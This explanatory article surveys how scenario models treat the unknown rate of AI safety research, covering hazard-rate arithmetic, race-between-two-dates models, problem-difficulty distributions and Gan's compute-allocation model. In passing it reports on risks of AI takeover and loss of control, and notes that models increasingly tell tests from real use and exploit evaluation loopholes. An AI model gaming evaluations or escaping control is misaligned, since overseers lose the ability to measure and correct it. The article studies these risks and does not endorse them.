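# Scenario analysis of AI safety progress when the rate of research improvement is unknown

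## What a scenario model is and which number it lacks

Scenario analysis is a way of reasoning about a future that nobody can predict with confidence. An analyst chooses a set of assumptions, works out what would follow, and then repeats the process with different assumptions. Researchers and governments apply the method to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to ask how a catastrophe might happen, how likely it would be under given conditions, and what a delay or a regulation would change. To answer these questions, they have to assume something about how fast AI safety research turns effort into protection, because nobody knows that rate.

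### Scenarios, forecasts and recommendations

Kahn and Wiener, two early practitioners of the method, defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and points of decision. *Polyscene* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The analyst lists the factors that could shape the future of a topic, identifies the "drivers" (the factors whose values distinguish one future from another), and writes a narrative that leads from the present to each of those futures. To be plausible, a scenario must be possible, be internally consistent, and bear on a decision that its audience faces. A scenario either meets these conditions or fails them, and meeting them does not make it more likely than another plausible scenario.

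The IPCC (2023), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, describes scenarios as plausible accounts based on consistent assumptions about driving forces, such as the rate of technological change. It says they are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Someone building an AI scenario must likewise choose how quickly AI improves and, if the scenario includes danger, how quickly safety improves.

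A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. Events can count for or against such forecasts, but they cannot refute a scenario in the same way, because its builder never said it would happen.

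*The Scenario Culture* (2019) explains why giving each scenario a probability often fails to turn scenarios into forecasts, using the price of electricity as an example. A scenario might specify the price year by year, but the real price will almost certainly not follow that exact path, so a probability for the path means very little. A handful of scenarios also usually doesn't cover everything that could happen. Calling them all equally plausible creates another problem, because readers may take this to mean that none is likelier than the rest.

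A recommendation is a statement about what somebody should do, and neither a scenario nor a forecast is enough to produce one. Sarma and colleagues point out that two officials who accept the same forecast can still choose differently, because they value different outcomes, have different options, or tolerate different amounts of risk. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios from the UK Government Office for Science, keeps scenarios separate from forecasts and recommendations. It leaves likelihoods out of scope and states that it is not government policy. It also assumes no new intervention by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against each future.

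Many AI scenarios include numbers, most of which are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of an event if some assumption holds. For example, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) starts its economic model from estimates by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario AI 2027. The group puts the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent if developers go at full speed through the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The probability falls to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

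Neither number is the group's probability of catastrophe outright. For that one also needs the probability of each condition:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | full speed) × P(full speed) + P(catastrophe | cap) × P(cap)

If these were the only two possibilities and were equally likely (an assumption made only to illustrate the arithmetic), the total would be 57.5 percent. Quoting the 75 percent alone leaves out the condition it depends on. Gan also compares the 75 percent with the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and with medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. These people disagree, but they were also not all answering the same question.

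Conditional figures are the useful ones for policy. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a particular action would change it. They urge forecasters to compare the outlook under different courses of action.

### Two kinds of research and a measure of danger

Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, through training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. The two kinds of research compete for the same chips. Capability research can also speed itself up, since a model that writes good software can help build its successor.

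Forecasts of catastrophe depend on how fast safety research advances relative to capability research. On Gan's account, a more capable model is more likely to pursue goals that nobody intended and better able to escape control, so danger rises with capability unless protection keeps up. Suppose, for illustration, that capability research doubles the danger every six months. Under that same capability forecast, the danger stays constant if safety research halves it every six months. After three years, it is eight times as high if each halving takes a year, and one sixty-fourth as high if each takes three months.

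"Danger" needs a unit before anyone can calculate with it. The usual one is the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet. Hazard rates add up over time, and their sum is the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe over the whole period is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. Gan works through a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, or 1 percent, that lasts for a year. Twelve months at 0.01 give H = 0.12, and 1 − e^(−0.12) is about 11 percent. The answer is a little under 12 because the danger in each later month applies only if the world has come through the earlier ones. Multiplying together twelve monthly survival chances of 99 percent leads to almost the same result.

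The cumulative hazard H and the probability of catastrophe P are nearly equal when the danger is low, but H grows faster than P as the danger rises. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent, while halving the hazard in the 1-percent-a-month example lowers it from about 11 percent to about 6. The same proportional cut in hazard can therefore produce a large or small drop in probability, depending on the starting hazard, which is a good reason to measure safety progress by the factor by which it cuts the hazard. A hazard rate can be greater than 1 because it is not a probability. At a rate of 1.2 a month, the chance of catastrophe within the month is about 70 percent.

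### Changing an input and doubting the model

A driver can estimate how long a 120-kilometre trip will take by dividing the distance by the speed. At 80 kilometres an hour it takes an hour and a half, and at 60 it takes two hours. Recalculating with one input changed is called sensitivity analysis, and it shows how strongly the answer depends on each assumption.

Now suppose that the route includes a ferry that leaves once an hour. If the driver reaches the dock a minute late, he waits almost an hour for the next one, and the first formula leaves out that wait whatever speed he enters. This is structural uncertainty, which is doubt about which model is right rather than about the numbers that go into it. Sensitivity analysis within the wrong model can give him a range of arrival times that are all wrong.

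Models of when advanced AI will arrive have both problems. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a human-level system. Sarma and colleagues report that modest changes to its biological inputs move the predicted date by decades. The Direct Approach, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, instead uses observed relations between computing power and performance. Its median arrival date is around 2033, compared with about 2040 in Cotra's 2022 update. Some of that gap may come from newer data, but the models also differ in structure, so varying the inputs of one would not turn it into the other.

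In a model of safety progress, both the rate of research and the model's other assumptions are uncertain. A modeller can try faster and slower rates and see how the probability of catastrophe changes. But the model may also assume, for example, that what researchers learn from today's systems will protect against much stronger ones. If that is false, the whole range of results is wrong.

### How analysts build AI scenarios

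The Government Office for Science builds scenarios through expert workshops. For its first set, in 2023, its team and more than 70 experts chose five factors that were both important and highly uncertain. They described two extreme outcomes for each, which made 32 combinations. They checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that did not make sense, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. In the 2026 update, the team split one factor in two, making six, and rewrote the evidence.

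One of the six factors is "security", which covers whether AI stays controllable and acts as intended. In the scenario Slow Burn, AI progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, developers neglect safety as they race one another, and misaligned systems pose severe risks. Experts rate each scenario's security on a five-point scale, which gives a level of safety in 2030 but not the rate at which research would produce it.

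Work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level, more often takes the form of a single detailed story or a quantitative model. The best guide to this work is the survey by Sarma and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation. The survey is limited in that language models wrote most of its prose, directed and checked by the human authors, who do not present it as a systematic review.

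The survey distinguishes scenarios with a slow takeoff, in which AI improves continuously and in public view, from those with a fast one, in which capability jumps ahead of what outsiders can observe. Tom Davidson's model quantifies the difference by tracing how AI speeds up the research that improves AI. AI 2027 follows one path in detail. Supporters of such stories say that they require critics to name the step they find implausible. Sceptics answer that a story can be implausible even if each step is plausible, since ten independent steps with a probability of 80 percent each have a joint probability of about 11 percent. This objection applies to a story read as a forecast and has less force against one meant to test a plan.

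AGI has not arrived, so nobody can score a forecaster on it, and success with short-range questions may not carry over. An earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones. Single teams or individuals usually build the influential models, and Sarma and colleagues found no systematic effort by independent researchers to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. They rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and specific dates as a weak one. Their proposed remedies include independent replication, competing models with different structures, and a shared record of each model's assumptions.

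The survey also sorts the disagreement among experts into three cruxes, or questions whose answers drive the different forecasts: whether present methods are enough to reach AGI, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how fast capability will grow once AI reaches human level. The productivity of safety research is not among them, which is understandable in a survey about timing. But it still matters to the survey's account of gradual takeoff, in which a slower path gives people time to develop safety measures. How much that time helps depends on how much safety a year of research produces.

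### The rate that nobody has measured

Safety productivity is how much protection a given amount of safety research produces. To be useful in a scenario model, it must be measured in units of hazard, for example as the percentage by which a month of research lowers the hazard rate from then on. Gan states that nobody has measured it in those units.

A laboratory can count its safety researchers, their papers and the share of its chips that they use, but none of these inputs and outputs converts into a change in the chance of catastrophe. Engineers know how well seat belts work because they can compare crashes with and without them, but there is no such record for a loss of control over AI, which has never happened. Test results can partly substitute for that record, but they are becoming less reliable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes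 that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

Modellers therefore supply the rate by judgment. Gan, for example, takes the AI Futures Project's two probabilities, 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent under a risk cap, treats the cap as a year's pause, and solves for the productivity that would account for the difference. He writes of the numbers in this scenario, "They are not estimates." Gan is open about where the rate comes from, but it depends heavily on the group's judgments. If the group had put the risk under a cap at 60 percent instead of 40, the same equation would have given a rate less than half as high.

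## Models that ask whether safety is solved before advanced AI arrives

The simplest way to include an unknown rate of safety research in a scenario is to compare the date when researchers solve alignment with the date when somebody builds dangerous AI. The model gives the probability that the solution comes first. It leaves out partial progress, because it assumes that safety research protects nobody until alignment is solved and that no danger remains afterward.

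### Two dates with constant rates

Let a be the yearly rate at which a solution arrives and c the yearly rate at which dangerous AI arrives. Each works like a hazard rate, with the solution or the dangerous AI in place of a catastrophe. If the rates stay constant, the average wait for each event is 1 divided by its rate. Over any short interval the chance of a solution is proportional to a, and the chance of either event is proportional to a + c. So whenever the race ends, the probability that a solution ended it is

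P(solution first) = a / (a + c)

With average waits of 15 years for a solution and 5 years for dangerous AI, a is 1/15, c is 1/5, and the probability that safety is solved first is 25 percent. If safety research goes twice as fast, a is 2/15 and the probability rises to 40 percent. The probability less than doubles because in some cases safety would have been solved first even without the faster research.

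Suppose a modeller thinks the doubled rate and a rate of zero are equally likely. The average rate is still 1/15, so the formula again gives a 25 percent chance of success. But the chance is 40 percent at the doubled rate and zero at the zero rate, so the correct answer is 20 percent. The answers differ because the curve of success against the safety rate is concave, meaning it flattens as the rate rises. Raising the rate from 1/15 to 2/15 adds 15 percentage points, while lowering it to zero removes 25. Any spread of possible safety rates has this effect, so using the average rate in the formula overstates the chance of success.

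Averaging waits instead of rates produces the opposite error. If the wait for a solution is equally likely to be 5 or 25 years, the average wait is 15 years and the formula again gives 25 percent. The correct figure is 33 percent, the average of 50 percent for the 5-year wait and about 17 percent for the 25-year wait. A safer method is to calculate the probability for each possible rate and then average the probabilities.

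If the rate is known and constant, the formula also still gives a 25 percent chance of winning the race after ten years of failed research. If the rate is uncertain, failure is evidence that it is low. In the example with a doubled rate or a zero rate, suppose five years pass with neither a solution nor dangerous AI. At the doubled rate, there was a 49 percent chance of a solution by then, so the probability of the zero rate rises from one half to about two thirds, and the chance of winning the race falls from 20 percent to about 14 percent.

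*Safety timelines* (2022), by the AI safety group Apart Research, calculates how likely alignment is to be solved before "weak" AGI arrives. At a gathering of fourteen people in London, the few who had a date for solving alignment arrived at 2037. The group turned this into a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years. It then drew dates from the curve and, separately, from a forecast of weak AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions. Alignment was solved first in 58.73 percent of the draws. Apart Research says the curve is only an illustration, so the result is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. In about 7 percent of the draws, alignment was solved before 2022, the year the group wrote the post. The curve also excludes the possibility that nobody ever solves alignment.

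Metaculus forecasters were much less optimistic when asked directly. In April 2022, according to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, they saw a 10 percent chance that somebody would solve the control problem, which includes alignment, before the first AGI. In the constant-rate formula, 10 percent means that safety moves at one ninth of the speed of AI, and 59 percent means about 1.4 times the speed of AI, a roughly thirteenfold difference. Some of the gap may come from definitions, because Metaculus counts a solution that arrives after AGI but before superintelligence as a failure, though the forecasters expected that interval to last only about six months. A later reading of Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, with 212 forecasters, has a median of 1 percent and a mean of 4.5 percent, so a minority was much more hopeful than the rest.

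### Problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody can estimate the safety rate from past solutions, because alignment needs to be solved only once. In *Prioritising under uncertainty*, an Oxford lecture, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) set out simple models for such problems. In an essay on the same subject, Cotton-Barratt defines a problem's difficulty as a threshold D. People achieve nothing until they have spent D units of resources, at which point the problem is completely solved.

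Now suppose that nobody knows even the order of magnitude of D. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating it as log-uniform, which means that every doubling is equally likely to contain it. D is then as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years as between 100,000 and 200,000. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the probability of success by the time total effort reaches z is the share of the logarithmic range already covered:

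P(success by z) = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Doubling total effort from z to 2z adds log 2 / log(y/x) to the chance of success, whatever the value of z. If the hardest plausible case is a thousand times as hard as the easiest, each doubling adds log 2 / log 1,000, or about 10 percentage points. Returns therefore diminish steeply. Over a range from 1,000 to a million researcher-years, the first ten points take 1,000 more researcher-years and the last ten take 500,000 more.

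After five doublings without success, only about half the logarithmic range is left, so the chance that the next doubling succeeds has risen from 10 to about 20 percent. It rises because the problem is assumed to be solvable somewhere below y. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under it, the chance of success in the next doubling stays the same after any number of failures. Both distributions assume that the problem can be solved, and he warns that some problems turn out to be impossible. If there is a 20 percent chance that alignment is one of them, then, judged from the outset, each doubling in the thousandfold example adds 8 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 10.

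The log-uniform assumption suits deep ignorance, which Cotton-Barratt roughly defines as assigning no more than 30 percent of the probability to any tenfold range. The thousandfold example slightly fails his test, since each tenfold range in it holds 33 percent. The assumption also does not hold when part of the job has a known minimum size. If a task needs at least 1,000 units of routine work, doublings below 1,000 do not raise the chance of success. Alignment may be like this if researchers cannot test the decisive methods until stronger models exist.

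Cotton-Barratt's result relates the chance of success to total effort, but a two-date model needs a chance per year. With a fixed number of researchers, total effort doubles more and more slowly. After ten years of work, the next doubling takes ten years and the one after that takes twenty, so the yearly chance of success falls. If the field grows by 20 percent a year, total effort doubles about every 3.8 years, and each year adds about the same chance. A constant safety rate therefore roughly describes a field that keeps growing exponentially, but it overestimates the chance of success in one that has stopped growing.

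### Scenarios for how hard alignment is

*Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early strategy statement by the AI company Anthropic, describes three scenarios for how difficult safety could be. In the optimistic scenario, safety is already nearly solved because techniques that existed in 2023 are largely sufficient, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers). In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it, so the rate of safety progress is positive and increases with effort. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system more capable than humans, so the rate is zero.

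If each scenario is assigned a probability of one third, purely for the arithmetic, and the chances of success are 100, 25 and 0 percent, the overall chance is about 42 percent. Doubling the safety rate in the intermediate scenario raises the overall chance to about 47 percent, a gain of 5 points, compared with 15 in the original example. Extra research doesn't change the chance of success in the other two scenarios, which is why Anthropic said it aimed its research mainly at the intermediate ones.

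Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, good results on today's models are about as likely in a pessimistic scenario as in an optimistic one, so they are weak evidence about which scenario is true.

Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, drew a finer scale of difficulty with five levels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. (P versus NP is an unsolved question about whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve.) *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates the total work each level would take. These estimates can be used to work out what each level implies for the safety rate.

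| Difficulty | Rough total effort | Implied safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Less than the field has already spent | So high that the race is over |
| Steam engine (safety work only) | 15,000 to 30,000 person-years | High, and rises with effort |
| Apollo (all rocketry that led to it) | About 3.5 million person-years | Low at the field's present size, and rises with effort |
| P versus NP | 6,000 to 60,000 person-years, by very few qualified people | Low, and hiring barely raises it |
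| Impossible | No amount is enough | Zero |

The essay estimates that all alignment work so far totals 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a central figure of about 10,000. If the field keeps growing at 20 percent a year, the total will pass the top of the steam-engine range in about six years and the Apollo figure in about 32. Beyond Apollo, the scale no longer measures the amount of work. P versus NP needs no more person-years than steam-engine safety did, but it may need a new idea that more funding cannot produce on schedule.

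Chatbots produced most of these totals, and two of them gave ranges for past alignment work that barely overlapped. The author judges that the field is about 10 percent done, or perhaps 20 percent if one leaves out routine detail. The essay then multiplies that share by the growth in total effort. In five years, 10 percent becomes 25 percent if the field grows by 20 percent a year, and 40 percent if it grows by 50 percent a year. This calculation assumes that the total amount of work is known. Cotton-Barratt's method, applied to a difficulty anywhere between 10,000 and 3.5 million person-years, gives a 16 percent chance of a solution within five years at the slower growth rate and 24 percent at the faster one. Both calculations favour faster growth, but completing 40 percent of the work does not mean having a 40 percent chance of success.

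Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, gave his view of the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks developers can manage if they only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, which he places at the trivial or steam-engine level. He also thinks that alignment could well be as hard as Apollo and that there is little evidence to rule this out. When he wrote, people could still check what models did by reading the record, and the misaligned behaviour they had found was easy to recognise. He is most worried about extensive training on long-running tasks in the real world, where gathering resources and influence is useful. Developers had done little of that training. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes his colleague Jan Leike making a similar point, that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because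 their models are not really superhuman. On this view, the quick progress of recent years shows how fast research moves on the easy part of the problem.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes even Hubinger's confidence about the easier cases. Steam engines took two centuries to make safe, and for much of that time they exploded and killed people. A quite solvable problem can still be unsolved when advanced AI arrives, because the outcome in the formula depends on the ratio of a to c.

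### *The Race to the End of Humanity*

*The Race to the End of Humanity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tests how much the two-date structure changes an estimate of risk. Its author, who has taught modelling in health economics, wrote it for a contest in which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control over AGI would be if AGI were developed by 2070.

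The essay starts from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which breaks AI catastrophe into a chain of six steps, assigns each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get the overall risk. The steps have no dates, so the model cannot represent a safety solution that arrives after advanced AI but before the catastrophe.

The essay's model keeps Carlsmith's steps and adds a length of time between them. It has three runners:

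- a catastrophe caused by AI that is out of human control;
- a solution to alignment, so complete that the risk of such a catastrophe falls to zero;
- an unrelated disaster, such as a pandemic, a lasting totalitarian government, or people's deliberate use of AI to cause mass death.

The outcome in this model depends on whether alignment is solved before advanced AI arrives. The author ran the simulation thousands of times, with AI always arriving before 2070. Each run used dates picked at random from the answers to the author's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. The author fixed the probability of each step at its average, so that any change in the result would come from the model's structure. If a respondent gave no date for a solution, the model treated alignment as impossible. The author admits to having no particular expertise in survey design and to asking some ambiguous questions.

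With these inputs, the version without dates puts the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe at 9.8 percent, and the version with dates puts it at 6.7 percent, about a third lower. The difference is an example of structural uncertainty, because the opinions about each step in Carlsmith's chain were the same in both versions. The author notes that much of the drop came from other disasters happening before AI could cause a catastrophe, rather than from safety research succeeding.

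The rest of the drop comes from the spread of the dates. The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution in 2060, so in a model that used only the medians, the solution would always come a few years too late. About 20 percent of the respondents expected the solution strictly before the catastrophe, and a model that draws from the whole range of answers includes them. Uncertainty therefore improves the outlook here, although it worsened it in the constant-rate example. Both results are possible because fixed dates make success either certain or impossible. When success is impossible, uncertainty can only raise its chance. If the median solution date had been 2050, fixed dates would have made success certain, and the same spread would have lowered its chance.

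The result also depends on which event safety research must precede. Only one respondent expected researchers to solve alignment before the invention of AI. Years may pass between that invention and a catastrophe, and in this model nearly all of the chance of solving safety in time falls in those years. An estimate that compares two dates is hard to interpret unless its author specifies whether the second date is the arrival of AGI, as on Metaculus, or the catastrophe itself.

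The author also tried moving the date of invention from 2024 to 2070, which roughly halved the risk. This is a reduction of about 0.1 percentage points per year of delay, though the author has little confidence in the figure. The author concedes that the model treats calendar time as the limit on alignment, when the limit might be money or expertise, in which case delay alone would not reduce the risk.

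### One step or many

Solving alignment in one discrete step is probably a poor model of how it would happen, as the essay acknowledges. Suppose the constant-rate example keeps its average wait of 15 years for a full solution, but the work is divided into three stages that each take 5 years on average. Dangerous AI also takes 5 years on average, so each stage, once begun, has an even chance of finishing before AI arrives. The chance of finishing all three in time is one half cubed, or 12.5 percent, compared with 25 percent in the one-step model. The chance falls because work with several stages rarely finishes very early, and safety, which is slower on average, usually has to finish early to beat AI.

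On the other hand, there is now a 50 percent chance that researchers have completed at least one stage when dangerous AI arrives. If each stage removed a third of the danger, they would on average have removed about 29 percent of it. The one-step assumption therefore overestimates safety if only a complete solution protects anyone, and slightly underestimates it if partial solutions help, which is a reason to model protection as accumulating gradually. The truth may also lie between these two cases, since Cotton-Barratt points out that one sub-question can account for almost all of a problem's difficulty, so that finishing the others helps little.

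In a footnote, the essay considers a milder definition of success, which also counts developing a test that shows whether an AI is aligned before it is exposed to high-risk situations, since governments might then ban unsafe AIs. Under this definition, a substantial share of the probability moved from AI catastrophe to success. The author guesses that a convincing model with several steps could halve the risk again, but left partial successes out of the main result.

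A single date for solving alignment also leaves out the chance that the accepted solution is wrong. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that lack of time is only part of the problem, because mistakes are lethal. It gives the example of scholars who agreed for centuries that the Sun went round the Earth, until observation changed their minds. Researchers could likewise agree on a wrong solution to alignment. A model can allow for this by multiplying the chance of finishing first by the chance that the solution works. Apart Research used 90 percent for a similar purpose, which would reduce a 25 percent chance of finishing first to 22.5 percent. But this adjustment may understate the harm of a false solution, since developers who believe in it have less reason to be careful.

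### Whether the two dates are independent

The formula a / (a + c) assumes that the date of a solution and the date of dangerous AI are independent, and Apart Research also drew its two dates separately. Suppose that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in 5 or 15 years, and a solution in 10 or 20. If the dates are independent, the solution comes first in one case out of four, with the solution in 10 years and AI in 15. If fast AI always goes with fast safety research, the pairs are 5 with 10 and 15 with 20, and the solution never comes first. If fast AI always goes with slow safety research, the solution comes first with a probability of 50 percent. The forecast for each date alone is the same in all three cases, so a survey that asks for the two dates separately cannot determine how likely the solution is to come first.

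There is good reason to think the two dates are connected. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many of the most serious safety problems might appear only in near-human-level systems, and that researchers could make little progress on them without such systems to study. Some safety methods also work only on large models. *Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions* argues that alignment research is much harder while models are small, so its pace depends partly on when advanced AI arrives. A single result can also move both dates. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better behaved but also more commercially valuable, and researchers have long disagreed about whether it counted as safety research. AI that helps with research would shift both dates too, although the formula gives the same answer if it speeds up both kinds of progress by the same factor.

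Suppose, as an extreme case, that the decisive safety work cannot start until near-human systems exist, and that dangerous AI follows two years later. At the original safety rate of 1/15 a year, the chance of solving safety in that time is 1 − e^(−2/15), or about 12.5 percent. In the independent model, doubling the average wait for dangerous AI from 5 to 10 years raises the chance of success from 25 to 40 percent. Here, the five extra years help only if they come after near-human systems arrive, in which case the window grows to seven years and the chance rises to about 37 percent. If they come earlier, the window is still two years and the chance does not change.

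## Models in which safety research builds up protection

A model can treat safety knowledge as a stock that starts at zero and grows as researchers work, instead of assuming that alignment is solved on a single date. Each month of research then makes AI somewhat less dangerous by lowering the hazard rate, though never to zero.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the main worked example in this section, follows a leading AI lab through the takeoff period. It is a single-author preprint by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and states that he checked all of the output.

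### How compute becomes capability and knowledge

At full speed, the lab uses 45 percent of its compute (its chips, and the data centres and electricity that run them) to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so it grows eightfold over a takeoff period of 18 months.

Gan measures capability, F, on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. It rises at the pace

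pace = φ(F) × √(xK)

where K is total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive that research is when the lab's best model has capability F. Because of the square root, four times the compute only doubles the pace. But the models also speed up the research that improves them, and Gan assumes that φ is ten times as high at the end as at the start. Eightfold compute multiplies the pace by about 2.8 and better models multiply it by 10, so research ends up 28 times as fast as it began. Capability takes 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and 3 months to cover the second.

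Safety knowledge, S, grows each month by

growth of S = a × σ × y(s)

Here σ is the yield, the amount of knowledge that a month of research adds at the usual 5 percent share. The factor a is safety productivity, the unknown rate, which Gan sets to 1 at the value he fits and to 0.5 if research produces half as much. The last factor is the learning multiplier, which depends on safety's share of compute, s:

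y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)

The first 0.5 in the multiplier represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab finds out by studying the models its customers already use. The rest grows with the square root of safety research's share of the lab's compute, so it has diminishing returns. If the lab raises that share from 5 percent to 100 percent, a twentyfold increase, the multiplier is 0.5 + 0.5 × √20, or about 2.74.

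Gan measures knowledge by the protection it provides: a stock of S divides the hazard rate by e^S, so adding 0.69 halves it. With his fitted yield of 0.0861 a month, the multiplier leads to these halving times:

| Safety's share of compute | Learning multiplier | Months to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.5 | 16.1 |
| 5 percent (the usual share) | 1 | 8.0 |
| 10 percent | 1.21 | 6.7 |
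| 25 percent | 1.62 | 5.0 |
| 55 percent (capability research stops) | 2.16 | 3.7 |
| 100 percent | 2.74 | 2.9 |

If these numbers are right, a lab cannot make up for weak research by doing much more of it. But the result depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. The model assumes that half of learning does not depend on compute and that the other half grows with the square root of compute. If all learning grew with the square root, the twentyfold increase in compute would multiply learning by 4.47. If half still did not depend on compute but the other half grew in proportion to it, the same increase would multiply learning by 10.5. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a second paper built on the same model, lists both numbers as assumptions.

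The learning formula also treats safety research differently from capability research, which benefits from more chips and better models. Safety learning depends on safety's share of the compute, so a lab that keeps the share at 5 percent learns no faster in month 18 than in month 1, although it has eight times as many chips and far better models. Gan tests variants that relax this assumption. In one, the part of learning that needs compute grows with the square root of the number of chips, and the lab learns about 1.9 times as fast by month 18. In another, the yield triples as models improve, but the lab finishes with only 37 percent more knowledge than in the main version because it has the strongest models for just a few weeks.

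A less visible assumption makes the model more optimistic. Each month of research removes the same percentage of the remaining hazard, however much the field has already learned. Returns diminish only as the lab puts more compute into a given month. In Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty, by contrast, each further step took twice as much total effort as the one before. If the hazard halves every 8 months, it halves seven times between month 8 and month 64 and falls to 1/128 of its earlier level. If it instead halves each time total research doubles, it halves only three times over that period and falls to 1/8.

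### State hazard and step hazard

The hazard rate in Gan's model is

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

The first term in the brackets, h(F), is state hazard, the danger added each month that a model of a given capability exists. A deployed model can act against its developers' intentions, and the longer people use it, the more chances it has to do so. The second term is step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Each advance in capability adds to this danger, so multiplying k(F) by the pace gives the danger per month. The distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Gan's mountain analogy, thin air harms a climber each day he stays high up, while his risk of falling depends on how far he climbs, not how quickly.

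This matters for any proposal to slow AI down. At the end of a full-speed takeoff period, state and step hazard are each about 0.60 a month, or 1.20 together. If the lab halves its pace, step hazard falls to 0.30 a month and the total to 0.90. But the same progress then takes two months instead of one, so the cumulative hazard rises from 1.20 to 1.80, because step hazard still adds up to 0.60 while state hazard doubles to 1.20. Slowing down in this way lowers the risk only if the lab learns enough in the extra time to offset the added state hazard.

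The factor e^(−S) reduces both hazards by the same proportion at every later capability level. Gan's main version assumes that safety methods transfer fully to later models, so a method that halves the danger of the first model also halves the danger of the last. At full speed the lab accumulates 1.55 units of knowledge in 18 months, which divides the final hazard by about 4.7. Without that knowledge, the hazard would reach 5.6 a month.

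Gan also assumes that danger rises with capability, so that three quarters of the cumulative hazard at full speed falls in the second half of the capability scale, and that half of all the hazard is state hazard. As a result, the hazard rate starts at only 0.0047 a month, and most of the danger is concentrated in the last three months. He also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, for instance because an AI that is more capable than human experts and still under control could help align its successors. If the danger continues, the 18 months contain only part of the risk. Gan runs variants in which state hazard continues after the takeoff period and shrinks as knowledge grows.

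### Where the 8.3 percent comes from

Gan takes the most important numbers for the equations from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. They include the two probabilities of catastrophe already mentioned, 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under a risk cap (which Gan calls a safety-case regime), and a takeoff period of 18 months at full speed. The group also judges that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore allows 12 months of delay.

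To get a rate of safety research out of these judgments, Gan places the year's pause that stands for the safety-case regime at the very start of the takeoff period. During the pause, capability does not change, safety research continues at its usual 5 percent share, and total compute stops growing. Afterwards the lab develops AI exactly as it would have done at full speed, but with a year's more knowledge. The yield σ then has to satisfy

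0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12σ)) / σ + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511

The first term on the left is the hazard from waiting a year with the initial model, whose state hazard starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as knowledge grows. The second term is 1.386, the cumulative hazard at a 75 percent probability, multiplied by e^(−12σ) to account for the year of learning. The number on the right is the cumulative hazard at a 40 percent probability. The solution is σ = 0.0861. A year's knowledge lowers the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, and waiting adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511. Since e^(−0.0861) is 0.917, each month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

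| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Judgment of the AI Futures Project |
| Catastrophe at full speed | 75 percent | Judgment of the AI Futures Project |
| Catastrophe under the safety-case regime | 40 percent | Judgment of the AI Futures Project |
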